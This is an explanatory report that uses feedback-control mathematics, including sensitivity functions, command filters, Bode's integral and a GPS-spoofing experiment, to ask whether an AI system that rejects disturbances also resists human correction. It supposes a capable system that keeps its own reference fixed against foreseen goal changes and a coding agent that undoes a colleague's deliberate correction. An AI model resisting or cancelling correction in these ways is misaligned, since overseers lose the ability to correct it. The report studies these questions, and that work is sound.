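# Does strong disturbance rejection make an AI system insensitive to human correction?

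## What do "disturbance rejection" and "human correction" mean?

In control engineering, disturbance rejection is a machine's ability to hold a quantity at a chosen value despite outside influences that push it away. A thermostat does this with a room's temperature, and an autopilot does it with an aircraft's altitude. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates, or even assists, correction by the people responsible for it, including being switched off. The two properties seem to conflict, because a correction comes from outside, and outside influences have little effect on a machine that is good at disturbance rejection.

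Whether strong disturbance rejection makes a system insensitive to human correction depends on where in the system the correction acts and how long it lasts. Control engineers worked out the relevant mathematics for simple machines decades ago. Applying it to AI systems relies largely on inference, which can go wrong at several points, so both terms need careful definition.

### The feedback loop

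*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of the engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, uses a thermostat to name the parts of a feedback control system. The controlled variable is the quantity the system holds steady, here the room's temperature. The reference, or setpoint, is the value on the dial. A sensor measures the controlled variable, a controller subtracts the measurement from the reference to get an error, and an actuator (here a gas furnace) acts on the room to shrink that error. A disturbance is an outside influence that moves the controlled variable away from its target, such as heat leaking out through the walls and roof. If somebody opens a window in winter, the room cools, the error grows, the furnace runs for longer and the room warms up again.

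In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the dial is set to 55°F until six in the morning, then to 65°F. The furnace brings the room to 65°F and keeps it near there by cycling on and off. The same system that offset the cold overnight therefore responds promptly to a change on the dial. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011), a survey that applies the same loop to human and animal behavior, treats the reference and the disturbance as the loop's two independent variables, which determine everything else, including how hard the furnace works.

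Strictly, the loop holds the sensor's reading steady. A thermostat near a lit fireplace will keep the heating off while a person in the study shivers. The textbook also repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

How strongly a feedback loop opposes a disturbance depends on its loop gain. This is the size of the opposing change that an error produces in one pass around the loop, relative to the error itself. The textbook illustrates this with a simplified car's cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade takes away 5 mph, so without feedback a car set for 65 mph climbs the hill at 60. If the controller opens the throttle ten degrees for every mph of error, each mph of error produces 100 mph of opposing change,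 which is a loop gain of 100. The hill then slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mph (5 divided by 101). That small error holds the throttle about half a degree further open, which adds back almost all of the 5 mph. "Cancelling" a disturbance means producing an effect nearly equal and opposite to it. Engineers call the fraction that remains, here 1/101, the sensitivity function.

Åström and Murray's textbook points out that feedback makes a system insensitive to variations in its own components as well as to outside disturbances such as hills and weather. If a furnace loses a tenth of its power, the thermostat runs it for longer and the room stays as warm as before. An overseer therefore could not cool the house by weakening the furnace a little.

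Loop gain also varies with frequency, that is, with how quickly an influence comes and goes. A furnace has time to respond to the slow chill of autumn, but not to a door that opens and shuts within ten seconds, because, as Åström and Murray note, both the heating plant and the sensor lag. Åström (2020) adds in *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides, that feedback reduces disturbances at some frequencies and amplifies them at others. Nor can a designer simply turn the gain up at every frequency. When a public-address system squeals, its loop has too much gain. "Strong disturbance rejection" therefore means strong rejection of influences within some range of frequencies.

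### Why goals bring disturbance rejection with them

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a reason to think that disturbance rejection is not limited to regulators such as thermostats. The essay defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency "despite perturbations". One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody uses a debugger to overwrite the guess while the program is running, it will still converge on the same answer. Another example is a crew of builders, who will replace in the morning any walls that were removed overnight. A satellite does not count as optimizing for its original orbit, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge puts it in.

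On this definition, then, disturbance rejection is part of what it is to pursue a target. The clause about perturbations in fact adds less than it seems to. A push that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point, and it tends toward the target from every starting point there. Any system that reliably gets to its goal from many different situations will for the same reason recover from being knocked from one of them into another. (A machine that looked at its surroundings once and then followed a fixed plan blindfold might escape this reasoning. It would also be a poor machine.)

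The implication runs only one way, because Flint's definition also covers trees and balls rolling into valleys, which hardly anyone would call goal-directed in the sense that matters for AI. An agent presumably also has to learn about surroundings that it did not know in advance. More important here, the definition requires robustness along only some dimensions. Flint considers a robot whose task is to move a vase to a certain place. The robot can cope if someone shifts the vase, but it may stop altogether if someone cuts a wire inside it. If someone changes the few memory cells that hold the destination, the robot delivers the vase somewhere else just as reliably. Flint calls this last property retargetability, and systems differ widely in it. A microscopic change generally won't send a ball to a different valley floor, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the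 genetic code in all its cells at once. So it seems that a system can strongly resist disturbances and still be very easy to redirect.

### What counts as a correction

The standard definition of corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the workshop paper that introduced the notion. An agent is corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and the paper lists four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

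Other writers define corrigibility more broadly or more narrowly. Paul Christiano, in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word in "the broadest possible sense", for AI systems that help people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it does and remain in effective control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalize a variant that covers only shutdown. Their agent shuts down whenever a human asks, makes sure that the human asks when it is necessary, and can always stop without leaving the human worse off than a neutral baseline. Researchers can test this variant by watching behavior, whereas the 2015 definition is partly about what an agent *attempts*. Carey and Everitt also reviewed the algorithms that researchers had proposed by then and found none that met all four of the original conditions.

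Soares and colleagues also describe a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators "regard as" a corrective intervention. This defines a correction by who makes it and for what purpose, while engineers define a disturbance as any influence that moves the controlled variable away from its target. One event can therefore be both. If a homeowner finds the house stuffy and opens a window to cool it, that is a correction, but it is also a disturbance, so the furnace will burn gas to counteract it. Most of the argument about feedback and corrigibility comes from this overlap.

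In this report, an overseer is the person or body entitled to correct a system. A correction is an input the overseer uses to try to change the system's behavior or goals. The overseer can attempt this in at least three ways.

The overseer can change the outcome directly by opening the window, carrying the vase back, or taking down the wall. These corrections act on the controlled variable itself, entering the system at the same point as disturbances such as the weather.

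The overseer can also change the goal, by turning the thermostat's dial, resetting the robot's destination or giving the builders a new blueprint. The correction enters at the reference, and the control loop carries it out. Carey and Everitt mention errors in a system's "beliefs, objective, or behavior", so correcting beliefs might deserve a separate category. In a thermostat the difference between changing beliefs and changing the goal hardly matters, because making the sensor read three degrees too high cools the room exactly as much as turning the dial down by three.

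Finally, the overseer can stop the system, which breaks the feedback loop rather than adding an input to it. The loop gain is then zero, and the equations of Powers and colleagues show that the disturbance alone determines where the controlled variable ends up. An unheated house, for example, drifts toward the outdoor temperature. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction" and say that it is straightforward to program simple agents to shut down at the press of a button. They worry about agents with enough autonomy and intelligence to consider disabling the button or talking the programmers out of pressing it.

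This three-way division combines Flint's vase robot, which one can obstruct, retarget or break, with the phrase "alter or turn off" from the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The division itself does not appear in either source.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that a system that cancels outside influences must also cancel human corrections, because corrections are outside influences. If this is right, making a system more reliable makes it less correctable, and no design can avoid that tradeoff.

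A thermostat with a working dial is enough to refute the strong form of the claim as worded. The phrase "cancels outside influences" is ambiguous, because it could mean all outside influences or only those that displace the controlled variable. Control engineers mean the latter. In Åström and Murray's diagram of a computer-controlled system, the operator's command signals enter separately from the disturbances and the noise.

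A defender of the strong form could reply that the dial works because the thermostat cannot move it. A system that could move its own dial, and that planned far enough ahead to treat a future change of goal as an obstacle to its present one, might hold the dial steady along with everything else it controls. On this reading, the strong form is a claim about capable systems, so the thermostat example does not settle whether it is true.

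According to the weak form, a system that cancels outside influences will also cancel corrections, unless its designers give corrections a separate route, meaning an entry point where the loop does not work against them. This is much more plausible, but it risks being empty, because one could always say afterward that any correction that worked must have had such a route. To have content, the weak form must predict what happens in a system without one. If the thermostat had no dial or power switch, the homeowner could influence the temperature only through the window. The weak form predicts that this influence would shrink as the loop gain rose, until it was negligible. If useful corrections still got through, for instance because they were too quick for the loop, the weak form would be false or at least need revision.

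### The loop as a model of an AI system

A coding agent is a present-day AI system that contains such a loop. It is a language model that edits a program, runs its tests, reads the failures and edits again until all the tests pass. The controlled variable is the number of failing tests, and the reference is zero. The test run is the sensor, the model is the controller, and its edits to the files are the actuator. A colleague's change that breaks a test is a disturbance, and a good agent will fix the damage without anyone asking. But if the colleague made the change deliberately, having decided that the program should no longer do what the test requires, the agent's repair cancels a correction.

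The thermostat example also shows how much the control-loop model leaves out. A thermostat controls one variable and has a dial that anyone can find. A language model's aim in a given task depends on its training, its instructions and the rest of its context, and there may be no single place where an overseer could read the reference, let alone reset it.

A simple loop also reacts only to its current error, which the textbook compares to driving in thick fog with only the nearest stretch of road in view. AI systems can look ahead and may foresee the correction. Because the model leaves this out, it makes correction look too easy. It also leaves out an AI system's ability to learn why something changed, which makes correction look too hard. A furnace cannot tell whether the homeowner or a burglar opened the window, but a coding agent can read a colleague's note explaining why the code changed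 and revise its goal accordingly.

A result about control loops bears on at most the first of the four conditions in the 2015 definition of corrigibility, which is that the system tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off. The other three have no counterpart in a control loop, since a thermostat cannot deceive its owner, repair its own switch or build a second thermostat. Sensitivity to correction, meaning that corrections have their intended effect, is narrower than corrigibility, because a system could be sensitive to correction now without doing anything to stay that way.

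In the basic loop, the overseer's push is also fixed in advance, like the weather, but real overseers adjust to what happens. A homeowner who opens one window and feels no cooler will open another, and will eventually look for the switch.

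## Does a feedback loop that cancels disturbances also cancel corrections?

A thermostat counteracts the cold from an open window and still follows its dial, and a few lines of algebra show how one feedback loop does both. The algebra assumes that the loop is stable, has had time to settle, and is linear, meaning that doubling an influence doubles its effect and the effects of several influences add up. Most household furnaces aren't linear because they are either on or off, so it helps to imagine a heater whose output rises smoothly with the error, the gap between the dial setting and the room temperature.

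### One equation for three influences

Every quantity is measured as a departure from an ordinary day in the house, so zero means "as usual". The controlled variable y is the true temperature of the room, and r is a change in the reference. The disturbance d is how many degrees an outside influence would move the room's temperature without feedback. The sensor error n is the reading minus the true temperature.

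The sensor then reads y + n, and the controller subtracts this from the reference to get an error of r − y − n. One pass around the loop multiplies the error by the loop gain, L, and the result is the heater's contribution to the room's temperature. Adding the disturbance gives

y = L(r − y − n) + d

The temperature appears on both sides because it determines the heating, which in turn determines the temperature. Collecting the y terms on the left gives

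(1 + L)y = L(r − n) + d

and dividing by 1 + L gives

y = Sd + T(r − n), where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

S is the sensitivity function, which came to 1/101 for the car on the hill. T is the complementary sensitivity function, the fraction of a change in the reference that appears in the controlled variable. Chen, in *Essentials of Control Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, arrives at the same three terms. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, let the disturbance act on the input of the process instead of its output, which multiplies its term by the response of the process itself. (They also write y for the sensor's reading and use another letter for the true value, a trap for anyone comparing the two sources.)

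With a loop gain of 99, S is 0.01 and T is 0.99. A portable heater that would warm the room by 10 degrees on its own now warms it by only 0.1 degrees, because the main heater cuts back by 9.9. If the homeowner turns the dial up by 10 degrees, the room warms by 9.9. If a lamp under the sensor makes it read 10 degrees too high, the room cools by 9.9.

An overseer might also push on the actuator, for instance by feeding the furnace extra gas. If the extra gas would have warmed the room by 10 degrees without feedback, it counts as a disturbance of 10 and leaves 0.1. (This assumes that the controller can still throttle the furnace.)

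The same arithmetic at other loop gains shows how the effects diverge as the loop gets stronger:

| Loop gain | Effect of 10 degrees as a disturbance | Effect of 10 degrees on the dial | Effect of a sensor reading 10 degrees high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −9 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −9.9 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −9.99 |

Chen also calculates how each influence changes the control signal, the command that the controller sends to the actuator. The three results are identical except for their signs, so the thermostat responds to the portable heater in the same way as it responds to the dial. In the example, the main heater's contribution falls by 9.9 degrees for the portable heater, rises by 9.9 degrees for the dial and falls by 9.9 degrees for the lamp. The outcomes differ only because the portable heater itself adds 10 degrees to the room, which the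 main heater's reduction then offsets, while the dial and the lamp add no heat.

The gap between the target and the true temperature, r − y, is S(r − d) + Tn, so turning the dial up by 10 degrees and letting in a draft worth 10 degrees of cooling open the same gap, and the loop closes it in the same way. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early theorist of self-regulating machines, illustrated the point with a searchlight in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A searchlight that follows an aircraft accurately swings through a wide range of angles while the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero, so its behavior can be called great activity or perfect constancy, depending on which variable one watches.

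The strong form of the claim is wrong because a feedback loop cancels the *error* that an outside influence produces, which does not always mean undoing the influence. The loop undoes a disturbance, but when the influence is a new reference, it cancels the error by following that reference.

### Why better rejection can mean better obedience

Adding S and T gives (1 + L)/(1 + L), which is 1 whatever the loop gain. *Limitations for SISO systems*, course notes on loops with a single input and a single output, introduces this identity as the "fundamental trade-off" of feedback design. The identity is good news for an overseer with access to the dial, because as the loop gain rises, the overseer gains as much influence through the dial as they lose through the window.

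The strong form of the claim is therefore false for a linear loop of this kind. The table shows that corrections made at the dial become more effective as disturbance rejection improves. Only corrections that enter the loop where the disturbances do become less effective. With a loop gain of 99, an overseer who wanted to warm the room by 5 degrees with portable heaters would need enough of them to warm it by 500 degrees without the feedback loop.

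The weak form fits the results much better. The first column matches its prediction for corrections without a separate route, since 10/(1 + L) shrinks toward zero as the loop gain L rises.

Ashby had reached the optimistic half of this conclusion without the algebra of S and T. His diagram has a regulator, a source of disturbances and a controller, C, the person or thing that chooses the regulator's target. If the regulator is perfect, the outcome matches the target whatever the disturbances, and a sequence of targets produces a matching sequence of outcomes. Perfect regulation therefore "gives C complete control over the output". Ashby adds that control may depend on regulation. For example, a helmsman cannot hold a ship to the captain's course if every gust turns it.

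This argument does support the claim that disturbance rejection serves the overseer, and it applies well beyond linear loops, because Ashby's regulator can be any device that gets the right outcome in every case. But it assumes the point in dispute, which is that the overseer can set the regulator's target. Ashby introduces the overseer, C, as someone "whom R must obey", where R is the regulator, and then shows how much C gains from that obedience.

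When influences come and go quickly, the sizes of S and T need not add up to 1, even though S + T = 1, because S and T then describe the timing of a response as well as its size. *Limitations for SISO systems* gives an example in which the loop passes reference changes at close to full size up to about 1 radian per second, but rejects disturbances only up to about 0.036 radians per second. At 1 radian per second, the output lags some 200 degrees behind the reference, more than half a cycle, so it is often falling while the reference rises and can hardly be said to follow it.

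### Falsifying the sensor

The reference r and the sensor error n enter the equation only as the difference r − n, so at every loop gain a sensor error has the same effect as an equal and opposite change in the reference. If the loop tracks its reference closely, anyone who can falsify the sensor's readings can therefore steer it as precisely as someone who can change the reference.

Control engineers face a more ordinary version of this problem. Textbooks usually treat n as random noise from an imperfect instrument, and *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that the function relating noise to output is the complementary sensitivity function with its sign reversed. Chen explains that engineers want a small response to disturbances and a faithful response to the reference, which both require a high loop gain, but also a small response to noise, which requires a low one. Åström and Murray observe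 that disturbances are typically slow and noise is typically fast, so designers usually resolve the conflict by making the loop gain high for slow influences and low for fast ones.

That compromise protects against a jittery instrument but not against a person who gradually falsifies the reading, because the loop follows slow changes best.

*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys) describes using false GPS signals to push a 65-meter yacht off course in the Mediterranean in June 2013, with its captain's cooperation. A transmitter on board sent counterfeit satellite signals to the ship's antennas. The false position drifted sideways at half a meter per second, slowly enough to pass for the effect of an ocean current. The captain steered against the drift and kept the apparent position within 200 meters of the planned line, but each correction moved the real ship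 off the line in the opposite direction. Once the ship was 200 meters off, the experimenters increased the drift to 2 meters per second. They stopped it at 700 meters, leaving the yacht on a course parallel to the one its crew believed they were on.

The captain was part of the feedback loop here, and Bhatti and Humphreys treat human and automatic track-keeping as the same kind of controller. The more diligently a crew corrects for currents, the more closely the ship follows the course set by the false signals. A crew that held a compass heading and ignored the satellite position would have had a loop gain of zero, so the false signals would not have affected its steering, but it could not have corrected for real currents either.

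The display gives little warning either. With a loop gain of 99, a sensor that reads 10 degrees high makes the room 9.9 degrees too cold, but the reading is only 0.1 degrees above normal. A real disturbance of 10 degrees that the loop has rejected leaves the same reading, so telling the two apart takes a second source of information. Bhatti and Humphreys built a detector that compared the satellite position with the position implied by the compass and the ship's speed. It missed the slow stage of the attack but usually caught the faster stage before the yacht was 700 meters off course. They calculated that the worst attacks had a probability of about 0.9 of carrying a ship more than 200 meters off course before any alarm.

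This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Bhatti and Humphreys also describe the grounding of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose, and the navigation unit began to estimate the ship's position from its compass and its speed through the water. The crew and the autopilot kept relying on the displayed position while the ship drifted 31 kilometers off course and ran aground near Nantucket.

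Feedback thus makes a thermostat's accuracy depend more on its sensor than on its furnace. If the furnace loses a tenth of its power at a loop gain of 99, the room's response to the dial falls by only about a tenth of 1%. If the sensor's readings are a tenth too high, the lasting error is about 9% of any change in the setting, according to a formula in *Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controllers* (Araki and Taguchi, 2003), a tutorial on a common type of industrial controller. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) states the general rule that control "cannot be any better than the accuracy" of the measurement of the controlled variable.

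According to the same work, a simple feedback loop senses only the variable it controls. It does not sense each disturbance or calculate a response to offset it, which is why it can cope with disturbances that its designer never thought of.

A coding agent that works until its tests pass seems to be exposed at the same place, because the test suite does the measuring. A colleague who edits a test to require different behavior changes what the agent builds without giving it a new instruction, and a saboteur could do the same. Whether the edit is a correction or a falsification depends on who was entitled to make it, which r − n does not represent.

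### Separating obedience from rejection

So far the controller has received only the error, the difference between the reference and the reading. Many controllers receive the reference and the reading separately and can treat them differently. Araki and Taguchi define a control system's degrees of freedom as the number of its responses that a designer can adjust independently. A controller that works from the error alone has one degree of freedom, because S + T = 1 means that choosing its response to disturbances also determines its response to the dial.

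This was a practical problem long before anyone worried about corrigibility. Araki and Taguchi simulate a process that responds gradually after a short delay. When they tune an ordinary controller with a classic formula for rejecting disturbances, changing the setting makes the output overshoot its new target by more than 50%. When they tune it for changes of setting instead, the overshoot nearly disappears, but the controller becomes substantially worse at rejecting disturbances.

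The remedy is to put a filter, F, between the dial and the loop. The equation becomes

y = Sd + T(Fr − n)

The filter appears in only one term. As Åström and Murray point out, it affects only the response to commands. In Araki and Taguchi's simulation, adding the second degree of freedom eliminates the overshoot and leaves the response to disturbances unchanged.

The control theorist Isaac Horowitz described such systems in 1963, but according to Araki and Taguchi, two decades passed before anyone tried to use the idea in this type of industrial controller. Plants seldom changed their settings then, so engineers could tune for disturbances and limit how fast an operator could change a setting, which acted as a crude filter of the same kind.

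Åström calls this division of labor a separation principle. The designer designs the feedback for disturbances, noise and robustness, and the filter for the desired response to commands. Åström is not writing about machines that disobey, but the same mathematics allows a filter that doesn't follow commands faithfully. With the loop gain still at 99, setting F to 1 gives the earlier result, in which turning the dial up 10 degrees warms the room by 9.9 degrees. Setting F to one half warms it by 4.95 degrees. Setting F to −1 cools the room by 9.9 degrees, and setting it to zero leaves the temperature unchanged however far anyone turns the dial. In all four cases, a disturbance of 10 degrees still changes the room temperature by only 0.1 degrees.

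A filter of zero amounts to a disconnected dial, so the example may look like a trick. Its importance is that excellent disturbance rejection is compatible with any degree of obedience, from full to none to perverse. An overseer who tested such a thermostat by opening windows and bringing in heaters would learn a great deal about S and nothing about F. The only way to find out whether the dial works is to turn it. (Even this gives no assurance about later, if the system is one that can foresee a change to its reference and act to prevent it.)

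Neither good disturbance rejection nor good reference following guarantees the other. Åström gives the example of a system that follows a change in its reference smoothly, but whose output grows without limit under a small, constant push at the actuator. A plot of only the first response would look fine. He warns that showing only some of a system's responses can be "strongly misleading", and that papers and books often do it.

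Setting the filter to zero removes r from the equation but leaves n, however, so the loop can still be influenced. An overseer whose thermostat dial no longer works can still cool the room by warming the sensor with a lamp. As long as a loop relies on its sensor to reject disturbances, someone can steer it through that sensor. This is a poor foundation for human oversight because it depends on deceiving the machine, an intruder can use it as easily as the homeowner, and it presumably fails once the machine has enough other sensors to detect the false reading.

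Some machines cannot have the second degree of freedom because only the error can be measured. Åström gives the disk drive and the atomic force microscope as examples. A disk drive's head senses how far it is from the center of its track, but not where the track and the head each are. The designer has no separate reference signal to filter, so the head has to follow the track as closely as it resists being knocked off it. Good disturbance rejection *does* make such a machine follow its reference closely, but it also means that anything able to move the track moves the head.

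Where separate measurement is possible, it can also rescue a correction that enters at the wrong place. Suppose that the homeowner insists on using the window, and that a device on the window measures how many degrees of cooling it will cause. Call this push c. If the controller adds c to the reference, with F set to 1, the push enters the equation twice, once as a disturbance and once as an instruction:

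y = Sc + Tc = c

The room cools by the full amount at any loop gain, and the loop still reduces the weather's effect to a hundredth of its size. Åström and Murray describe the more common use of such a measurement, called feedforward, in which the controller offsets a measured disturbance before it causes an error. Reversing the sign makes the controller let the measured influence through instead of cancelling it.

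The calculation depends on c containing only the homeowner's push. If the device also picks up the wind, the controller lets the wind change the room temperature too. If somebody tampers with the device so that it reports an open window when the window is shut, the controller still lowers the reference, and the room cools by 99% of the false reading.

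## Do the limits of feedback guarantee that some corrections get through?

A thermostat with a loop gain of 99 reduces the effect of a homeowner's push to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. But no real loop can hold its gain that high for every kind of push. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a formula for this tradeoff. Roughly, a loop that shrinks the effects of some influences must magnify the effects of others. An overseer who has lost access to the dial should therefore always have some push left that works. But this is a weak safeguard for human correction, because the pushes that still work are mostly not the ones an overseer needs.

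### Bode's integral

The identity S + T = 1 holds separately at each frequency. Bode's formula instead links what a loop does at one frequency to what it does at all the others. For a closed loop that is stable, and a loop gain L with at least two more poles than zeros,

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of L's unstable poles)

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. Frequencies are in radians per second, and one full cycle per second is about 6.3 of them. |S(iω)| is the size of S for a steady back-and-forth disturbance at frequency ω. Its natural logarithm is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where the loop amplifies them.

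In the lecture slides *Fundamental Limits*, Zheng (2024) explains poles as the modes of a system, meaning the motions it makes when nothing acts on it. A mode with pole p changes in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time. The temperature difference between an unheated house and the outdoors decays exponentially, so the house has a negative pole. A broom balanced upright on a palm tips over faster and faster, so it has a positive pole, which engineers call unstable. Complex poles describe oscillations, and the real part gives the rate at which the oscillation grows or decays. The poles in Bode's formula belong to L, so they describe the controller and the process with the feedback disconnected.

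Zeros are the values at which L is zero, and only their number matters here. If L has at least two more poles than zeros, then at high enough frequencies, doubling the frequency cuts the loop gain to a quarter or less. Most physical loops meet this condition because every lag in the heater, the sensor or the wiring adds a pole.

If L has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. On a graph of ln|S| against frequency, the area below the axis then equals the area above it. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pressing the curve down in one place makes it rise in another. Gunter Stein, who worked at Honeywell and taught at MIT, gave a well-known lecture on the formula, *Respect the Unstable* (1989). *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) reports that he called it a law of "conservation of sensitivity dirt", where the dirt is sensitivity that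 a designer can move to other frequencies but can't eliminate.

### Why the area is fixed

L and S are functions of a complex variable s. Ordinary frequencies are the values s = iω, which lie on the vertical axis of the complex plane. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, prove Bode's formula by integrating ln S around a closed path that runs along this axis and returns by a huge semicircle on the right. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral around such a path is zero if the function is smooth everywhere inside it.

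Suppose first that L has no unstable poles. Because the closed loop is stable, S is never infinite to the right of the axis. It is never zero there either, since that could happen only at an unstable pole of L. So ln S is smooth inside the path, and the integral around the whole path is zero. On a semicircle of radius R, ln S is roughly −L, and L is no larger than about 1/R². The semicircle has length πR, so it contributes at most on the order of 1/R, which vanishes as R grows. The vertical axis must therefore contribute zero, and because its upper and lower halves mirror each other, each half contributes zero too.

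At an unstable pole, L is infinite and S is zero, so ln S goes to minus infinity. The path has to go around that point, which adds π times the real part of the pole to the final formula. When feedback stabilizes an otherwise unstable system, the area of amplification must therefore exceed the area of reduction.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the integral a more physical interpretation. They show that when L has no unstable poles, the integral equals π/2 times the change that feedback causes in the sum of the system's poles. If L has at least two more poles than zeros, feedback cannot change that sum, so it can make some modes die out faster only by making others die out more slowly.

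The condition on poles and zeros is essential. Seron and colleagues give the example L = K/(s + 1), which has one pole and no zeros and could describe a room with a heater and a sensor that both respond instantly. Feedback moves the pole from −1 to −(1 + K), the integral is −πK/2, and the loop does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. The waterbed effect therefore does not occur in every feedback loop, but it appears as soon as the heater or the sensor lags too.

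### A camera on a boat

The loop L = k/(s(s + 1)) is about the simplest that meets Bode's condition. It could describe a camera on a boat, with a motor that keeps the camera pointing in a fixed compass direction. The controller commands a motor speed equal to k times the error. The motor takes about a second to reach that speed, which gives the factor s + 1, and the speed accumulates into an angle, which gives the factor s. The disturbance is the swinging of the boat, which turns the camera with it. Suppose an overseer who wants the camera to point elsewhere can only turn the boat.

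Substituting L into S = 1/(1 + L) gives

S = s(s + 1)/(s² + s + k)

This loop is stable for every positive k, and L has no unstable poles, so the areas of reduction and amplification are equal. The table gives the camera's swing as a percentage of the boat's.

| k | Boat swings once a minute (0.1 rad/s) | Every 2 seconds (3.2 rad/s) | Every 0.6 seconds (10 rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110% | 101% |
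| 10 | 1% | 330% | 111% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 12% | 1,000% |

At k = 10 the motor removes 99% of a slow swing but more than triples a swing that repeats every two seconds, because it responds with a lag. By the time the motor has turned the camera left to offset a swing to the right, the boat is already swinging back to the left, so the motor adds to the motion it should oppose.

Raising k from 10 to 100 makes the loop ten times better at reducing slow swings and moves the amplification to higher frequencies. The loop reduces swings below √(k/2) radians per second and amplifies those above it, so the boundary rises from 2.2 to 7.1. If an overseer had learned to influence the camera by rocking the boat every two seconds, only 12% of the rocking would reach the camera after this change.

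### Spreading the amplification out

Bode's formula fixes the net area under ln |S| but not how that area is spread across frequencies. Suppose a designer wants to hold |S| at 0.1 for all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, with no unstable poles. This reduction covers an area of ln 10, or about 2.3, which amplification at higher frequencies must match. If the loop can spread that amplification evenly between 1 and 10 radians per second, |S| averages about 1.3 there (the exponential of 2.3/9). If the amplification has to fit between 1 and 2 radians per second, |S| averages 10.

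A designer could in principle spread the amplification over so many frequencies that nobody would notice it. Emami-Naeini and de Roover consider this rarely practical because it requires excessive bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the loop can act. Seron and colleagues derive a bound from the usual practice of keeping the loop gain low at high frequencies. If the loop gain must stay below a given curve above some frequency, little amplification can occur above that frequency, and the rest must form a peak at lower frequencies.

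In some systems, the increase in |S| can't be spread out. Zheng's example is a car in reverse, whose center of mass first moves the wrong way when the driver turns the wheel. In such a system, L has a zero with a positive real part. Francis and Zames proved in 1984 that making |S| arbitrarily small over any band of frequencies then makes it arbitrarily large at some other frequency.

### Two unstable aircraft

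The best-known application of the formula is to the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that flew between 1984 and 1992. It was so unstable in pitch that no pilot could have flown it without a computer. Its unstable pole was at about 6 per second, so a small deviation doubled roughly every 0.12 seconds.

Stein's analysis, as Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, recounts it, replaces the true sensitivity curve with straight lines on a logarithmic plot. |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second, the range over which the aircraft has to respond well. It then stays at a constant peak, M, up to 40 radians per second, the highest frequency at which the hardware can usefully act, and above that it is 1. Putting this shape into Bode's formula gives

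M = exp((π × 6 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

Without the instability, the same calculation would give 1.08. The military specification was a phase margin of 45 degrees, which means the loop should tolerate that much extra lag before becoming unstable. A peak of 1.31 or less would guarantee this, but a peak of 1.73 guarantees only about 34 degrees. The design teams had argued for years about which of them was at fault. Stein said that if they had done this calculation at the start, they would all have agreed that "this thing is going to be marginal".

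Grauer, an engineer at NASA, returned to the method in 2025 for the X-59, a supersonic aircraft. He first checked Stein's work against detailed models of the X-29. For one flight condition, he numerically integrated ln|S| for three versions of the control loop with different peaks. All three integrals came to 9.5872, which is π times the unstable pole of 3.05, as Bode's formula requires. His models also supported Stein's limit of 40 radians per second, but not Stein's explanation for it. Stein had attributed the limit mainly to airframe vibration and the speed of the flight computer. In Grauer's models, it came mostly from an actuator that began to lag at about 20 radians per second and a part of the control law that compensated for the lag, so the limit depended on software as well as hardware.

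The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its frame also starts to vibrate at about half the frequency. Grauer estimated the usable bandwidth from the hardware alone, and the formula then predicted lower peaks than 203 detailed models of the aircraft showed. The models nonetheless had adequate stability margins when he checked them directly. He concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

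This matters for oversight because the theorem gives an exact value only for the total area. An overseer would need to know the peak's height and frequency to use the peak, but even specialists with full models of an aircraft could not reliably work out the height from the area.

### Amplification is not obedience

A disturbance that gets through, even one that grows on the way, need not do what the overseer wanted. At k = 10 the camera swings 3.3 times as far as a boat that rocks every two seconds, and about a fifth of a cycle out of step with it. Averaged over a cycle, it still points in its original direction. To leave it pointing ten degrees to the left, the overseer needs a push that lasts, and the loop is at its best against lasting pushes. (Whether it can cancel one completely depends on a further property of the controller, integral action.)

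The pushes that get amplified are also fast ones, and oversight is usually slow, because people take minutes or months to notice a problem, talk it over and act. In the example, |S| is close to ω/k for slow swings of the boat, so at k = 10 less than 0.02% of a swing that takes an hour reaches the camera.

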